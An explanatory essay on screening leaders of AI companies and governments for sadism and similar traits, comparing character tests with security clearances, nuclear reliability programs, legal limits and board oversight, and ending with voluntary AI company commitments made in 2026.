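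Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be intelligent and self-controlled, and therefore hard to detect. They point out that existing measures of psychopathy give weight to impulsiveness, although a callous person who can wait and plan is probably more dangerous than one who can't. People with a clinical diagnosis are also a misleading guide, because they were usually diagnosed after committing a crime or because they couldn't cope. A successful and disciplined person may never meet a psychiatrist, so a brain test trained to recognize diagnosed psychopaths might miss them.

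Leaders also have much more help than ordinary test takers. They can hire coaches and lawyers, study published research on the test, and practice. Years of performing in public may also make them better at controlling how they appear.

It would also be very hard to check how well a test works on leaders. To estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 61 people who truly had the trait. If 3% of leaders are sadistic, researchers would have to study about 2,000 leaders to find that many, and use some other method to establish which of them were sadistic. The world has far fewer heads of state and leaders of major AI companies than that. Researchers could instead study mayors, army officers and managers of medium-sized companies, and hope that the results also apply to people with more power.

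Finally, many of these people are never hired or appointed by someone who could screen them first. A founder with a controlling share of the votes appoints the board, and a head of state may have won an election. Voters could demand that candidates take a test, as they have sometimes demanded tax returns, but a candidate who scored badly could still win and take office.

### Judging leaders from a distance

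Researchers who can't test a leader sometimes rate the leader's personality from biographies, speeches and news reports. These ratings can summarize a pattern of conduct, such as breaking promises or humiliating subordinates. They may also help predict a leader's behavior. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen in which American presidents rated higher for altruism were less likely to use military force.

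Hindsight can seriously distort biographical evidence. A biographer who knows that a ruler killed millions is likely to notice childhood cruelty, and may overlook the same behavior in a ruler who did some good. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this could exaggerate the link between leaders' traits and the harm they caused. They also warn that experts who rate living politicians may be biased, and that people readily see malice in opponents and excuse it in allies.

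Contemporaries have often misjudged dictators. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Winston Churchill thought Chamberlain had been foolish, but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." Harry Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann note that politicians may say such things to preserve an alliance, so these remarks may not show what Churchill and Truman thought. Many others suspected the dictators, but they had no objective evidence, and accusing a rising leader was dangerous.

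Sadism is especially hard to judge from a distance because it involves a private feeling. A purge could come from pleasure, fear, ideology or calculation. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, reported that Hitler loved a film of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him, and had it shown repeatedly. If Speer's account is true, Hitler's enjoyment of the film is much better evidence of sadism than the executions. But we have to take Speer's word for it, and he had strong reasons to distance himself from Hitler after the war.

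A fair test would give raters descriptions of many leaders' early lives, including leaders who turned out to be harmless, with names and later events removed. The descriptions would have to come from sources written before the leaders took power, because later biographers already knew the outcome. If the raters could identify which leaders went on to commit atrocities, their method would deserve some trust.

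Even a successful method would only give probabilities for a group. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have that person's permission. Voters and boards can still judge what a leader has done, and they don't need a diagnosis to conclude that someone who torments employees shouldn't be put in charge of more people.

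### Security clearances and nuclear workers

Althaus and Baumann compare their proposal to security clearances. For a top-secret clearance in the United States, investigators interview a person's colleagues, friends, neighbors and current or former spouses, and review medical and psychiatric records. Some agencies also use a polygraph. People accept these checks for jobs with access to state secrets, though few would for an ordinary job, so the public may tolerate intrusive screening when enough is at stake.

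The comparison with security clearances is less helpful on whether character tests work. Clearance investigators mainly want to know whether someone will protect secrets, so they look for things like debts, foreign ties, crimes and dishonesty. Clare Diane Harris knows of almost no clearance process that uses manipulation-proof measures of malevolent traits, except perhaps careful background checks and covert behavioral tests. She adds that the SWAP, a personality assessment tool, already has a National Security Edition, though the tool focuses on clinical diagnoses. She also argues that the leaders of organizations building transformative AI should face at least as much scrutiny as clearance holders, and currently do not.

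Checks on nuclear workers are a closer match, because they concern a person's mental fitness as well as loyalty. US rules require nuclear power plant operators to arrange a psychological assessment before letting a worker enter sensitive areas unescorted. Supervisors and co-workers then watch for worrying changes in behavior. The US military runs a similar reliability program for people who work with nuclear weapons, and commanders can remove someone from those duties.

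An AI company could copy two features of these programs. They continue after hiring, so they can respond to changes that a single test would miss. They also combine screening with other safeguards. Under the military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, so a dangerous person who passes every check can misuse one only if their partner fails to notice or object.

The checks also don't cover the person at the top. The president can order a nuclear launch without passing the reliability program required of the officers who would carry it out, and has access to secrets because of the office, without needing a clearance. Screening everyone at an AI company except its chief executive would leave the same gap.

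### Law, privacy and misuse

United States law limits how employers can screen people. Disability law restricts medical examinations of applicants and employees, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a questionnaire psychiatrists use to diagnose mental illness, was a medical examination. It is unclear whether courts would say the same of a test for everyday sadism, since sadism isn't an official diagnosis, but a test for a personality disorder or a recording of brain activity would be riskier for the employer. Another federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, so a private AI company usually couldn't copy that part of a clearance check.

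The European Union's AI Act forbids using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work from their bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. A program that inferred pleasure from a candidate's pupils or brain waves might fall under this ban. The safety exception may not cover judging someone's character, though the program's makers could argue that it served safety.

A cut-off score could also discriminate against men, who score higher than women on most sadism scales. An employer who used one would have to show that the score was relevant to the job.

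Althaus and Baumann accept that testing may be unfair because it judges people by traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. They reply that employers already select for intelligence, which people can't do much about either. But a leaked sadism score could brand someone as evil, which a low intelligence score doesn't do, and could ruin their career and marriage, even though four out of five people labeled sadistic might not be. Fear of this could also make people less honest with researchers and therapists, which would damage the research that better tests depend on.

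Misuse is an even greater danger. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label political opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia and confined them in hospitals. Althaus and Baumann hope that people would come to trust a test as an "objective arbiter of good intentions", but that trust would make a false result more damaging than a rumor and give a corrupt tester more to gain by faking one.

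The testers would therefore need to be tested too, as would the people who tested them. Blind scoring could limit the problem. Suppose three laboratories in different countries each receive coded recordings from a candidate and 50 volunteers, without knowing which are the candidate's. A laboratory that wanted to fail the candidate would have to fail people at random, and comparing its scores with those of the other two would expose it. The candidate could also appeal and have an independent expert rescore the recordings. Whoever held the code or designed the test could still cheat, but a conspiracy would need more people.

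Misuse inside a company would be easier. For example, a manager could order a personality review of a safety researcher who had objected to the release of a new AI system. If the researcher failed, her colleagues couldn't tell whether she was dangerous or merely inconvenient. A company could reduce this risk by testing everyone in a given position, along with their managers, at fixed times and letting nobody order an extra test.

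### Oversight instead of character tests

The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for paying less attention to whether leaders are bad people and more to the oversight, feedback and incentives they face. This has the advantage of not requiring anyone to detect a hidden trait. A board that can stop a cruel chief executive can also stop a careless or deluded one. Oversight also doesn't label anyone, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary audit but doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

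*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes what such oversight might involve in a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). A board would approve firm limits on the AI systems' authority, and the project would prepare detailed plans for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

Harris agrees that governance matters but says it would not fully protect an organization from malevolent people, and she objects to treating the two approaches as alternatives. She quotes a review of nonprofit scandals, which found that researchers had studied organizational remedies, such as audits and internal controls, but not remedies aimed at individuals. She also notes that Boddy, who has called for psychopathy screening of public leaders, uses the collapse of the energy company Enron as an example, and that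 the book MacAskill was discussing covers Enron too. The case fits both views, since the fraud required people willing to commit it and a board that failed to stop them.

To compare testing with oversight, suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 3% chance that a new leader is cruel and will do terrible harm if nobody intervenes. The test with a sensitivity of 30% reduces the risk to 2.3%, while oversight that stops nine out of ten such leaders reduces it to 0.3%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the test reduces the risk to 0.7%, which is lower than the 1.5% left by oversight that stops only half of them. Using both is better than using either alone, as long as the board doesn't relax its oversight after a good test result.

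Screening seems most useful where oversight is weak, but a weak board is unlikely to enforce a test and could do little with the score. A board that can make a founder take a test, and remove him if he fails, already has considerable power over him. Screening could still help, for example by prompting a strong board to watch a new chief executive more closely, or by keeping someone out of a position from which they could later weaken the board.

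Cruel rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks, some of whom refuse orders or leak information. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one person, those checks would disappear. This is a reason to care more about that person's character, but also to prevent anyone from having such control. Althaus and Baumann think many of the best ways to keep malevolent people from power may already exist, including democracy and the separation of powers.

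### What companies and governments require

As of early December 2026, no AI company has announced that it screens its leaders or staff for sadism, spitefulness or similar traits, and no law or government commitment requires companies to do so.

The nearest thing to a sadism screen for people who might direct powerful AI is a background check meant to protect the models from theft and tampering. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insider threats include background checks on certain employees and contractors. Such a check might reveal a conviction for assault, but not a taste for cruelty that had never led to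 trouble.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. These measures address what the AI systems do and whether the company's controls work, but not the character of the people in charge. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

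The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. These commitments are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' findings. A truly independent committee could ask for background checks or personality tests, but the published commitments don't call for them.
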